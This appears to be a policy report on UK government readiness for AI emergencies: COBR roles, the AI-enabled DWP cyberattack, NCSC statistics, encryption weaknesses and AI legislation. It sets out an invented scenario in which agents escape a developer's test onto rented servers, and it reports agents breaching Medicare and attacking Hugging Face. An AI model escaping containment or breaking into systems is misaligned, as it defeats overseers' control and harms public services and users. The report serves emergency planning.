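COBR relies on a lead department for each emergency, with the others in support. The health department leads on an epidemic and the environment department on a flood. This avoids a lot of arguing, because the lead department already has the experts, the contacts and usually the legal powers. The system works less well when an emergency is unlike any department's everyday work.

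COBR also needs a trigger, such as a flood or a bombing. A jump in AI capabilities may not provide one, since the evidence can be ambiguous for months. A standing committee that sees the same measurements every few weeks has a better chance of noticing the change and deciding what to do about it.

Who chairs COBR also matters. Boris Johnson missed the first five COBR meetings on Covid, in January and February 2020, and Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, chaired them instead. The lead minister usually chairs, as Johnson's defenders pointed out. His critics replied that the disease was about to affect every department, and that only a prime minister could have made them all take it seriously in February. A fast-moving AI shock could raise the same difficulty, because it might look like one department's problem for the first few days.

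### An illustration: a call on Friday night

The following case applies the published arrangements to an invented event. The government may have secret plans that would fill some of the gaps.

At 9pm on a Friday in London, 1pm in California, an American AI developer discovers that it has lost control of a model. Several hundred agents running on the model have escaped from a test onto rented servers in several countries, including Britain. The company has shut down some of the agents but cannot find the rest. Its head of safety decides to tell the British government.

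A company in trouble should not have to choose whom in government to call. It could call AISI, whose staff it knows, the NCSC, which handles cyber incidents around the clock, or Narayan's office. Its chief executive might ring Burnham, who has been speaking to the heads of the leading companies. Any of these calls would probably reach the right people eventually, but the first person to answer might not be able to deal with the problem alone. A researcher at AISI might understand it at once but have no authority to act. The NCSC's duty officer would have the authority to start a cyber response, but might need AISI to explain why blocking one server would not end the incident.

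The company might also not call at all. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Dame Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask which reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. She asked for a reply by 18 September. The 24-hour reporting rule in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might apply to a British data centre that the agents had broken into. But a data centre that found the agents at nine on Friday could wait until nine on Saturday to report them.

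Officials would first have to check that the caller was genuine. A convincing fake of an executive's voice would be an easy way to trick a government into disconnecting its own systems. In an earlier article on readiness, the Institute for Government warned that even digital tools might not detect increasingly sophisticated deepfakes, and that society might come to rely on large technology companies rather than government to verify information. On the night of the call, the government would be relying on a technology company to verify news about that same company. Officials could rule out a fake caller by ringing back on a direct number from a list drawn up beforehand, but they still wouldn't know whether a genuine caller was playing the problem down.

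By eleven o'clock the news has reached the OPMC. Narayan, Vallance, Haigh and Romeo each have a good claim to be the one who calls Burnham. Someone calls him, and he asks for COBR to meet. He may not be in London. The Stack reported that his second office, No.10 North, operates from Heron House in Manchester, and as the city's mayor until recently, he may well spend Fridays there. He can join by secure link if it works and the people he needs are on the call.

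The meeting then needs a lead department, and there are at least three candidates. The Home Office would lead if ministers treated the event as a crime or a threat to national security. The business department has inherited part of DSIT and deals with technology companies. The OPMC has AISI, which understands the problem best, but the OPMC exists to support the Prime Minister, not to run operations across the country. Burnham could quickly choose one during the crisis, but that department might have had no reason to prepare.

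Ministers have the most control over the government's own systems. They could tell departments to disconnect services that the agents might reach, and have the NCSC warn hospitals, banks and power companies. Police could investigate the servers in Britain. Miliband could ask the American government to press the company and to share what its agencies knew. It is doubtful that ministers could legally order the company to do anything, because Parliament has not clearly given them that power.

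The company has volunteered the information, so it would probably cooperate with most requests. The hardest decision might be whether to make a request that it would willingly accept. Suppose that the only sure way to stop the agents was to switch off the model everywhere, and that British hospitals and banks used the same model for routine work. Switching it off would immediately disrupt those services to prevent harm that might never come. AISI could estimate the danger and the NCSC could list the services at risk, but ministers would have to weigh one against the other. A Cabinet committee that had considered this choice in advance would be a great help.

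**What the public hears.** By Saturday morning the story has leaked. After the DWP attack, Burnham advised benefit claimants "not to worry", according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Two days later, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against such attacks, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). The statements are compatible, since Burnham was talking about a particular incident and Narayan about attacks in general. But in an emergency like this one, many people would hear Narayan's advice as a reason to ignore Burnham's, and some might rush to move their money. COBR would need to agree one message and one person to deliver it.

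On Sunday the company reports that it has stopped every agent. The government would want an independent check before reconnecting anything. AISI has the skills to do this, but to do it properly it would need the company's internal records, which it would have to ask for.

The night would go best if the company was honest, the right people answered their phones and Burnham decided quickly, all of which is possible. The weak points are at the start of the response, because nobody has publicly said whom a developer should call, who then tells the Prime Minister, or which department takes charge.

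### How the committee could fail

The easiest way for a committee to fail is to stop meeting. The National Security Council once had a sub-committee of ministers to deal with threats, hazards and contingencies, including pandemics. Johnson's government removed it from the list of committees in July 2019, about six months before Covid reached Britain. The sub-committee had not been especially active, and nobody can show that keeping it would have saved lives. Still, when Covid arrived, no group of ministers had been working on pandemics.

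Burnham's interest in AI is recent, so it is unclear how long his committee will stay active. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that he had earlier said he had to be persuaded to have a Cabinet minister for AI at all. He deserves credit for changing his mind after AISI's warnings and the DWP attack. But prime ministers tend to focus on the most recent problem, and if the winter passes quietly, hospitals or the cost of living may displace AI. Barker noted that, judging by Burnham's first four months, his timetable for AI could shift dramatically.

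A shortage of suitable staff would be harder to spot. Every Cabinet committee has officials who circulate papers and write up decisions, but an AI committee also needs people who can tell ministers when a company's explanation is implausible. Most of those people work at AISI, which is already busy with testing, or at the AI Taskforce, which is busy with growth and public services. If neither assigns staff to the committee, ministers may end up discussing whatever paper a department happened to send.

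Outside experts can help, but many of the best ones work for AI companies or hope to. In her September letter, Onwurah said Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. She asked what safeguards were in place. Clifford's case concerned research funding, but a committee deciding whether to believe an AI developer in an emergency would face a similar problem. It would need to know before the meeting which of its advisers had ties to that developer.

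Rival departments also want different things from AI. The business department wants AI companies to invest in Britain, the Home Office worries about what criminals and hostile states will do with their products, and the Treasury wants the growth but would rather not pay for the precautions. Burnham's committee must both promote AI and manage its risks, so these arguments will take place inside it. They are healthy when ministers are writing a strategy, but less so when the committee must decide whether to ask a large investor to switch off its main product after spending most of the year trying to attract that investor.

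A separate safety committee would avoid this, but ministers who only ever discussed the dangers might recommend precautions that the rest of the Cabinet ignored. A joint committee seems better if its chair is willing to overrule the ministers who want growth. Burnham has the authority to do so, but he may not want to, given that in July he was promising that AI would "power a new industrial revolution".

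MPs would struggle to detect any of these failures, because Cabinet committees meet in private and the government does not publish their minutes. Dame Meg Hillier once pressed Keir Starmer to publish the minutes of his mission boards, the groups he had set up to pursue his main goals. Starmer said he needed to think about it and made no commitment, according to Dunton in *PM acknowledges 'risks' with increased use of AI in government*. He argued that the boards were a place to generate ideas and push teams hard. Ministers need to speak frankly, above all about security, but Burnham could publish how often the committee meets and who attends without revealing its discussions. That would be enough to show whether the committee was still active.

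### What the committee could settle in advance

Critics could fairly say that governments create committees when they do not know what else to do. Khan objected to Burnham's announcement by saying that "Principles are not laws", and the same could be said of committees. A committee will not give AISI access to any models, and it cannot make a company in California tell the truth.

The case for such a committee is that many of the gaps in the Friday-night example could be closed without new laws, money or foreign help, if several ministers agreed and the Prime Minister insisted that they do so. The committee could name the department that leads if a developer loses control of a model, and the minister who takes the chair if Burnham is unreachable. It could give companies one phone number to call. It could also agree which AISI measurements would automatically trigger a meeting of ministers,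 so that nobody had to decide during an ambiguous week whether calling one would look alarmist.

Perhaps most usefully, the committee could decide what officials may do without asking. During the DWP attack, for example, officials could take services offline quickly because they had rehearsed it, even though stopping people from making new benefit claims was a serious step. AI agents can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to assemble a dozen ministers, so officials should probably take the first steps in an AI emergency without waiting for them.

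Two committees might work better than one. From mid-2020, Boris Johnson's government ran its Covid policy through a strategy committee, which Johnson chaired, and an operations committee, which Michael Gove chaired and which met much more often. Burnham could copy this by keeping the largest decisions for himself and asking Haigh or Narayan to chair a smaller group every week. This would save him time and give someone else practice at running the meeting.

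The government already has some material for rehearsals. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, by Aldane, describes possible futures that the Government Office for Science developed to help officials make "more robust" policy. Such scenarios are good for testing whether a policy would survive in a different world, but less good for testing whether officials could reach anyone at AISI late on a Friday night. To test that, officials would have to run an afternoon's exercise with the ministers who would be in the room in a real crisis, and with an AI company's staff taking part by phone.

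## Protecting public services from AI-assisted attack

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was the first AI shock that Burnham's government had to manage in public. The DWP, which spends more than any other department, kept paying people but closed most of its online services. The government has not said who attacked the DWP or how they got in.

### What happened at the DWP

Staff detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026), though MPs and ministers have usually dated it to the Friday. The department described it as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems. As a precaution, officials disconnected the websites for the state pension, Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and Personal Independence Payment (PIP, a disability benefit). On Friday,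 Downing Street said there was no evidence that anyone had targeted other departments.

Burnham acknowledged to the Liaison Committee that taking services offline might look bad, but said officials had done it to protect people's personal data. Disconnecting a website closes one route for an intruder to get in or copy records, and gives investigators time to work out what has happened. Given how little officials could have known that night, and that a website can be reopened later but stolen records can't be recovered, the decision looks right even if the attackers turn out to have failed.

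It is less clear how quickly officials acted. *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026) dates the first suspicious activity to Wednesday evening and the shutdown to Thursday. If so, the attackers may have had a night and part of a day before officials disconnected the services. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News gives a much shorter gap and is probably more reliable. The investigation should settle the timing, because Burnham cited the shutdown as evidence of a "well-rehearsed plan".

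The shutdown left the 8.4 million people on Universal Credit unable to reach their online journals, which they use to report changes and exchange messages with staff, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). Faisal added that the shutdown disrupted new claims for Universal Credit and PIP, along with Tell Us Once, a service that lets a bereaved family report a death to several parts of government at once.

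The department makes about 2.5 million payments a day, and said that regular payments continued as normal. But Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), an entry in an online list of AI incidents, noted that some claimants had reported missed or delayed payments. Both accounts could be true. If one payment in a thousand had gone wrong, 2,500 people a day would not have received money they were expecting, even though 99.9% of payments were unaffected.

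Jobcentres and phone lines stayed open, and the department moved 600 civil servants to the phones, or one extra person for every 14,000 people on Universal Credit. Most claimants would not have needed to call in any given week, but the department would need many more staff to run for long without its websites.

Universal Credit came back online on Wednesday 2 December, six days after the attack, while the pension and PIP services stayed down, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). The next day, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reported that access might still come and go. Officials had evidently practised shutting services down. They may also have practised restoring them, but two days after the attack they could not say when services would return.

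The full damage is still unknown. The department found "no evidence of customer data loss", though Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, pointed out that some affected systems held personal data. An intruder can copy a file without changing it, so investigators often have to study system logs for weeks before they can rule out theft. A minister, Lilian Greenwood, told an MP in a written answer on 3 December that the department had not estimated the cost of the attack (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

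### What "enabled using AI tools" means

Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", and later in the same answer said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street was more careful that afternoon, saying only that the evidence "suggested" AI tools. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, was also more careful, telling the Commons that the government "believed" AI tools had enabled the attack and that it would take time to establish who was responsible (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). Nobody has said which agency made the assessment.

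An attack's speed is reasonable but indirect evidence that the attackers used AI. An AI agent can try one way into a system, read the error message, write new code and try again within seconds, and it can do this all night on many systems at once. But ordinary software is also fast, and criminals were using it to scan for weak systems and guess passwords long before AI agents existed. Investigators would learn more from tools the attackers left behind, or from an AI company's records of how someone had used its model. The government may have such evidence but not want to reveal it while it is looking for the culprits.

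Even if the assessment is right, "enabled using AI tools" covers a wide range of attacks. It could describe a hacker who asked a chatbot to fix a few lines of code, or a group of agents that found its own way in and decided what to do next. Martin noted that Burnham did not say which he meant. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, objected that the "AI hack into DWP was done by humans", according to Faisal. Somebody probably did choose the target, and the police would need to find that person whatever tools they used. But the amount of work the AI did still matters for defence, because a person with capable agents can attack many more systems than a person without them.

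Canada's government said on the same day that attackers had used AI tools against its networks. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) observed that neither government had published evidence. The two similar statements make it more plausible that such attacks are becoming common, but neither attack confirms anything about the other.

The most useful thing the government could find out is how the attackers got in. On 24 November, two days before the DWP attack, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said attackers elsewhere were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that organisations use to test their own defences by having AI agents attack them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that one framework, Artex, was getting the most attention. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited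 were new, and that a typical attacker would have all the tools the agents had.

The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC said that attackers were combining these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). This makes the attacks harder for AI companies to prevent, because they can close a customer's account but cannot withdraw an open model that someone has already downloaded.

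If the DWP's attackers worked this way, they probably got in through a weakness such as a poor password or an out-of-date server, and ordinary security would have stopped them. It might not have been enough if they used a leading model to find a previously unknown flaw. The NCSC takes this second danger seriously. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in early December, warned that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation.

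### The November statistic

According to Burnham, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If so, November's total was more than six times the monthly average for that period. Faisal reported that public sector organisations were particularly affected. But neither Constantin nor Faisal gave any counts when they reported Burnham's claim, so we can't tell from it how many attacks there were. The claim would be true if the NCSC received 13 reports in November after 12 in the previous six months, or 1,201 after 1,200.

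It also doesn't follow that November was six times as bad as October. The invented figures below all satisfy Burnham's statement.

| Pattern | May | June | July | Aug | Sept | Oct | Six-month total | Nov | November compared with October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 6.5 times |
| Rise from September | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 2.6 times |
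| Doubling every month | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 63 | 64 | 2 times |

A minister would respond differently to each pattern. A sudden jump in November might come from one criminal group or one newly popular tool, and could fade just as quickly. Steady monthly doubling would be much more worrying, because six more months would multiply November's figure by 64. The NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen a "marked rise" since September, which fits the second pattern best, but confirming this would require the monthly counts, which the NCSC could probably publish without helping any attacker.

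Some of the increase may also come from changes in reporting. An organisation has to notice an attack, decide to report it, and recognise that the attackers used AI. The NCSC often talked about AI-assisted attacks in November, and in a post on the 24th it told security staff what to look for. Some staff may then have reported attacks they would have ignored in the summer, or described as AI-assisted what they would previously have called an ordinary break-in.

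The NCSC's assessment changed during November. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping to find many more weaknesses, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC said a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. The two statements may be about different things, since the attacks used old weaknesses and the surge was in newly discovered ones. But the rise may also have been under way for two months before the NCSC was confident enough to announce it.

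The statistic and the NCSC's description of the attacks are together fair evidence that AI-assisted attacks increased sharply in the autumn. But the statistic is a poor measure of the harm they did, because a failed attempt on a parish council and the DWP attack could each count as one report.

### Reviews and money

Experts will lead the DWP's review of lessons from the attack, and the Cabinet Secretary will commission the review of every department's cyber defences. Martin wrote that it was unclear how the separate investigation into the cause differed from what normally happens after an attack on the government.

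In January, the government admitted in its Government Cyber Action Plan that its approach to its own security had failed over many years. It also gave up on a target of protecting every government organisation from known weaknesses by 2030. Ministers therefore already knew that many departments were vulnerable, so the new review of all departments would be most useful if it produced a short list of the systems most at risk, with a named official who had to fix or disconnect each one.

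The review should not wait for the investigation to finish. In the week of the attack, Whitehouse advised every organisation to get control of its "external attack surface", meaning everything that an outsider can reach over the internet, and to be ready to detect and respond to an attack. Departments can start on that without knowing who attacked the DWP. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs AI models against test networks to see how far the models get. Departments could run similar exercises on copies of their real systems to find out which ones an AI agent could break into.

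Fixing the problems will take longer than finding them. Horne said in November that big technology companies were repairing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on much of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. AI helps them do this. But each update also shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, so a department that takes months to install it may be worse off than before. Some old government systems are also hard to update without breaking something that depends on them.

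Louis Mosley of Palantir, a software company, made a similar argument after the DWP attack. He said that AI models find weaknesses faster than defenders can deal with them, and that defence still works at "analogue speed". Palantir has an interest in this view because it holds more than £600 million of contracts with the NHS, the Ministry of Defence and police forces, but the view is consistent with what the NCSC has said.

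The Budget's £500 million and the £200 million from the last Spending Review are a lot for AISI but not much for the whole public sector. If Britain's roughly 32,000 schools received the entire £500 million, each would get about £15,600, which might pay for better backups and some expert help but not for a security specialist. The Prime Minister's Office also did not say over how many years departments would spend the money.

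Public services need more protection partly because organisations put off repairs for years to save money. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed, and called for urgent investment. Many organisations avoided serious harm while attackers had to find each weakness by hand, but AI agents make it easy to search everywhere, including small councils and schools that few skilled hackers would have bothered with.

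The government intends to publish its National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, after repeated delays. The plan, which Downing Street has called a "generational upgrade", may show how the government will spend some of this money. But it is mainly about protecting businesses and the wider economy, while January's plan covers government itself, so the new plan may not explain how to prevent another attack like the one on the DWP.

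### Why the bill may not cover government

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the government's main attempt to make organisations protect themselves. It updates 2018 regulations for sectors including energy, transport, health and drinking water, each with a regulator that can demand improvements and impose fines. The bill adds data centres and managed IT providers, which run computer systems for other organisations. The sectors in the 2018 regulations do not include benefits, pensions, schools or councils.

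One reason to treat government departments differently is that ministers can order them to improve their security without passing a law. Another is that fining a department would mostly move public money between government accounts, and might leave the department with less to spend on security. But ministers had the power to give such orders for years before the DWP attack, and the government itself said in January that the results were poor. A regulator could inspect a department before an attack and publish what it found, which would embarrass ministers in a way that an internal review does not. The European Union chose this course in its 2022 directive on cybersecurity, which covers central government bodies.

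Downing Street's promised amendment would only commit ministers to review whether the new rules should cover departments. Parliament would still have to pass the bill, somebody would have to carry out the review, and ministers would then have to act on it. Downing Street gave no date for any of this. A short delay is defensible because the DWP investigation may show which rules would have helped, but a long one would leave a private water company with stricter legal duties than the DWP, which pays the state pension.

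Oddly, the current plan would also make the duty to report an attack depend on who runs the system. If a private IT company ran part of a department's systems, the bill would require it to report a serious attack within 24 hours, but the department's own staff would have no such duty if they ran the same system.

The 24-hour duty would probably not have changed much in the DWP's case, because the department was already working with the NCSC within two days and probably sooner. The duty would be more useful when a victim wants to keep an attack quiet. The NCSC described agents attacking many organisations' systems "in quick succession", so an early report from one victim could help it warn the rest. As introduced in November 2025, the bill also required a fuller report within 72 hours, which would give the NCSC time to send a first warning before anybody knew all the details.

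The duty would also give the NCSC a more reliable count of attacks in the sectors the bill covers. The number of reports would almost certainly jump when it came into force, because organisations that had not been reporting attacks would start to do so. Burnham or a successor would then need to avoid presenting better reporting as another surge in attacks.

### Advice to the public

Narayan's advice to open a second bank account, which Barker reported, is sensible for someone who can follow it. If an attack disabled one bank for several days, a customer with some money at another could still buy food and pay rent. The second account would have to be with a different banking group, because banks that share an owner may also share computer systems.

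But a second bank account would have done nothing for most people affected by the DWP attack. Their banks were working, but they could not make a claim or report a change online. The advice could even have failed in a banking attack if it had happened in the same week. A claimant whose usual bank was down would have needed to tell the DWP to pay into the other account. Unable to update their details online, they would have had to ring the same busy phone lines as everyone else.

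A second account is also least useful to people with no money to put in it, including many benefit claimants. They need the DWP to be able to make emergency payments by phone or at a jobcentre when its websites are down. The DWP attack partly tested this, and the department should be able to find out how long people waited.

Narayan has also said that a breach like Australia's Medicare case "seems likely". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not find out until September. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

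A breach of this kind would be a harder test for Britain than the DWP attack. The DWP's plan began when its staff noticed something wrong, but the Australian government learned of the breach about three months late. Officials cannot use a plan for taking services offline if they do not know they need it. The 24-hour rule has the same limitation, because an organisation cannot report an attack it has not detected. The AI developer might know about the breach first, but getting developers to report such incidents quickly is a different problem from making a hospital or power company do so.

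Narayan's candour has some value because people who expect disruption may cope with it better. But a second bank account would not protect anyone's medical records, and a minister who tells the public that a breach is likely should also say what the government is doing about it and what people should do when it happens.

### The encryption warning

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

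The companies first told the US government, which briefed the NCSC. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the NCSC then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, though it too saw no immediate threat.

The warning reached Britain before any known attack. The NCSC's confirmation suggests that it received enough detail to judge the discovery and had people who could do so. Few countries have that expertise, and fewer have close enough intelligence ties with the United States to make use of it, so this is one of the better signs of British readiness.

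The information came through Washington, which is less reassuring. The US government chose to share this discovery and had good reason to, because Britain and the United States exchange secrets that depend on sound encryption. It might be slower to share a discovery that gave American agencies an advantage, or one made during a dispute between the two governments. Burnham spoke to Amodei a week before the announcement, but nobody has said whether the subject came up.

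The warning will be hard to act on because replacing encryption means finding every place where an organisation uses it, including old software, payment systems, door locks and medical devices, and then updating or replacing each one. In March 2025, the NCSC advised organisations to identify by 2028 what they needed to change, make the most important changes by 2031 and finish by 2035. It set those dates with future quantum computers in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027.

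A company that builds AI can usually change its systems faster than a government department with thirty-year-old software, so the NCSC could not simply adopt the companies' date. But the old timetable assumed that the danger was some years away, and ministers can no longer be sure of that. The review of all departments' cyber defences would be a good opportunity to ask each one to list where it uses the older encryption. Any department that cannot do this will struggle to protect itself if the NCSC's advice changes from "no immediate threat" to something more urgent.

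## Deciding whether to legislate now

British ministers have no general power to make an AI developer disclose what it knows about a model, submit the model for testing, delay its release or switch it off. Burnham has indicated that governments should agree international principles before Britain passes an AI bill. Two parliamentary committees want new legal duties without waiting for that agreement, and more than 70 MPs and peers have asked him to ban the most advanced systems.

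### What the law allows today

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government intends to pass, but Labour has not introduced a bill to fulfil it. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), said in October that the government had concentrated on non-legislative measures, such as summits and institutions that test AI.

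The nearest thing to an AI safety power is in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which amended the Online Safety Act 2023. The amendment lets the Secretary of State make regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from "the use of AI services for the commission or facilitation of priority offences", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Ministers had not used the power by mid-October.

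Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, written before the measure became law, reported that this power would let ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. But the power covers a narrow range of dangers. Priority offences are serious crimes listed in the Act, and the list that Parliament passed in 2023 includes fraud and foreign interference but not computer hacking. It is also hard to say who is committing an offence when AI agents escape from a test run by their own developer, and a jump in capabilities need not involve any crime.

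The 2026 Act also created an offence of developing or supplying AI chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The offence lets prosecutors charge a developer afterwards, but it doesn't let ministers hold back a release.

Regulators have stronger powers over particular kinds of harm. In October 2023, for example, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, threatened to make Snap stop offering its My AI chatbot in Britain until it had properly assessed the risks to users' privacy. Snap did a more thorough assessment and kept the chatbot. So a British regulator can put pressure on an American company, but the Commissioner could not have used the same power against a model that handled personal data lawfully, even if it was good at hacking into power stations.

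In an emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, though Boris Johnson's government did not use it even for Covid. The Act lets ministers make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and if existing law is inadequate. These regulations can prohibit activities and requisition property, so they could probably force a British data centre to disconnect its servers. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. The emergency must also have happened or be about to happen, which would be hard to show for a model that might cause harm some months after its release.

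| What ministers might want to do | Legal powers now in force | Voluntary arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information about a model | No general power; regulators can ask about matters such as personal data and illegal content | Developers share some of their findings with AISI |
| Compel a safety test | No general power | Developers give AISI access to some models before release |
| Delay a release | No power on the ground of danger alone | A developer can choose to wait if AISI finds a problem |
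| Order a shutdown | Possibly within Britain, through emergency regulations | A developer can agree to switch a model off |

The first two rows may soon change. In October, the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Parliament has not yet passed the bill. If it does so with the clause intact, Britain will have legislated on frontier AI before reaching any international agreement, though without a dedicated AI bill.

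Parliament could give British officials the power to inspect a company anywhere, but they could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco without the company's consent or American help. They would have more influence over a company that wanted to sell its models or employ staff in Britain, because ministers could make cooperation a condition of doing either. It is unclear whether ministers would use that influence against a large investor.

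### Why Burnham wants principles first

Burnham told MPs that his four guardrails would get governments "all talking the same language". He added that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom about AI and described its role in the G20 as convening others, according to Byrne's transcript. If Parliament wrote its own definitions of an incident or an independent check this winter, ministers might have to amend them after the negotiations, and might find it harder to compromise on definitions they had just defended in the Commons.

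The next reason is that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts this, even though it wants new legal duties. An agreement that included both countries would cover far more of the danger than any Act of Parliament could.

In July, Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, argued that AI firms "won't come here" if Britain overregulates (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). This is a reasonable concern, but she also named high energy costs and weak capital markets as deterrents, and the government would still have to fix those if it never passed an AI law.

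Byrne's committee makes nearly the opposite argument. It thinks people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so better safety rules would help growth. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth, which could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. These figures show how much is at stake, but they don't settle the argument because they estimate the effect of AI, not of regulating it.

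Ministers may also have chosen this order because they disagree about what a bill should contain. Breese (2026) reported on 8 October in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. A week earlier, Narayan had said there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between it and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Ministers who disagree can more easily support international principles, which can be general, than a bill, which has to specify exactly who must do what.

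### Why waiting is risky

The main argument against waiting is that an AI bill might not become law before the next general election, which is due by August 2029. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and almost thirteen months later it is still not law. If they introduced an AI bill straight after the G20 summit in November 2027 and Parliament took as long over it, the bill could not become law before December 2028. Even a modest delay after that could leave the job to another government.

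Parliament can move much faster when it has to. In April 2025, it sat on a Saturday and passed a law in one day that let ministers take control of British Steel's blast furnaces. Parliament could do the same for AI, which is probably the best argument against the claim that Britain must legislate now or be helpless. But ministers would first have to recognise the emergency and know which powers they needed. A one-day bill about escaped AI agents would be much harder to write well than the steel bill, which dealt with a known company and a few furnaces in Scunthorpe.

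Britain would still need a law if it signed an international agreement. A treaty does not create duties for companies in Britain until Parliament legislates, and a political declaration has even less legal force. If the Manchester Compact required developers to report incidents, Burnham would still need an Act to punish a developer that failed to. Ministers therefore lose little by drafting a bill during the negotiations, even if they leave some definitions open until the talks end.

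The European Union has already legislated. Its AI Act lets the European Commission request information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and, if necessary, order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. This applies to American developers too, because the EU regulates what companies sell in Europe, wherever they built it. Britain could do the same, but its market is much smaller, and a company might release its models elsewhere first. This approach is also much less useful against a model that a company uses only for its own research.

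The case for waiting is strongest for a comprehensive AI law, because other countries' rules will affect how well such a law works. It is weaker for powers to see and test models and to be told about accidents. Ministers evidently accept some of this, since they proposed the October clause.

### The November report by Byrne's committee

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, followed an inquiry opened only five weeks earlier. On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the MPs that they had left over safety concerns. The committee put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major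 new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It then questioned AISI and senior officials.

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and made recommendations on each. Byrne was right to tell Burnham that the guardrails echo much of this work. The two lists overlap roughly as follows.

| Burnham's guardrail | Related gaps in the committee's list |
|---|---|
| Human control | Too little control over how companies train, contain and internally use their models; no power to restrict or halt deployment |
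| Transparency about risks | No mandatory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent verification | No statutory access to models; no independent verification of safety claims; no proof of safety before release |
| AI as a force for good | Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models |
| No clear counterpart | No definition of acceptable harms and risks; inadequate liability and redress |

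The guardrails describe how developers and governments should behave, while the committee asked what happens when they don't. On human control, for instance, it pointed out that nobody in government has the legal power to intervene.

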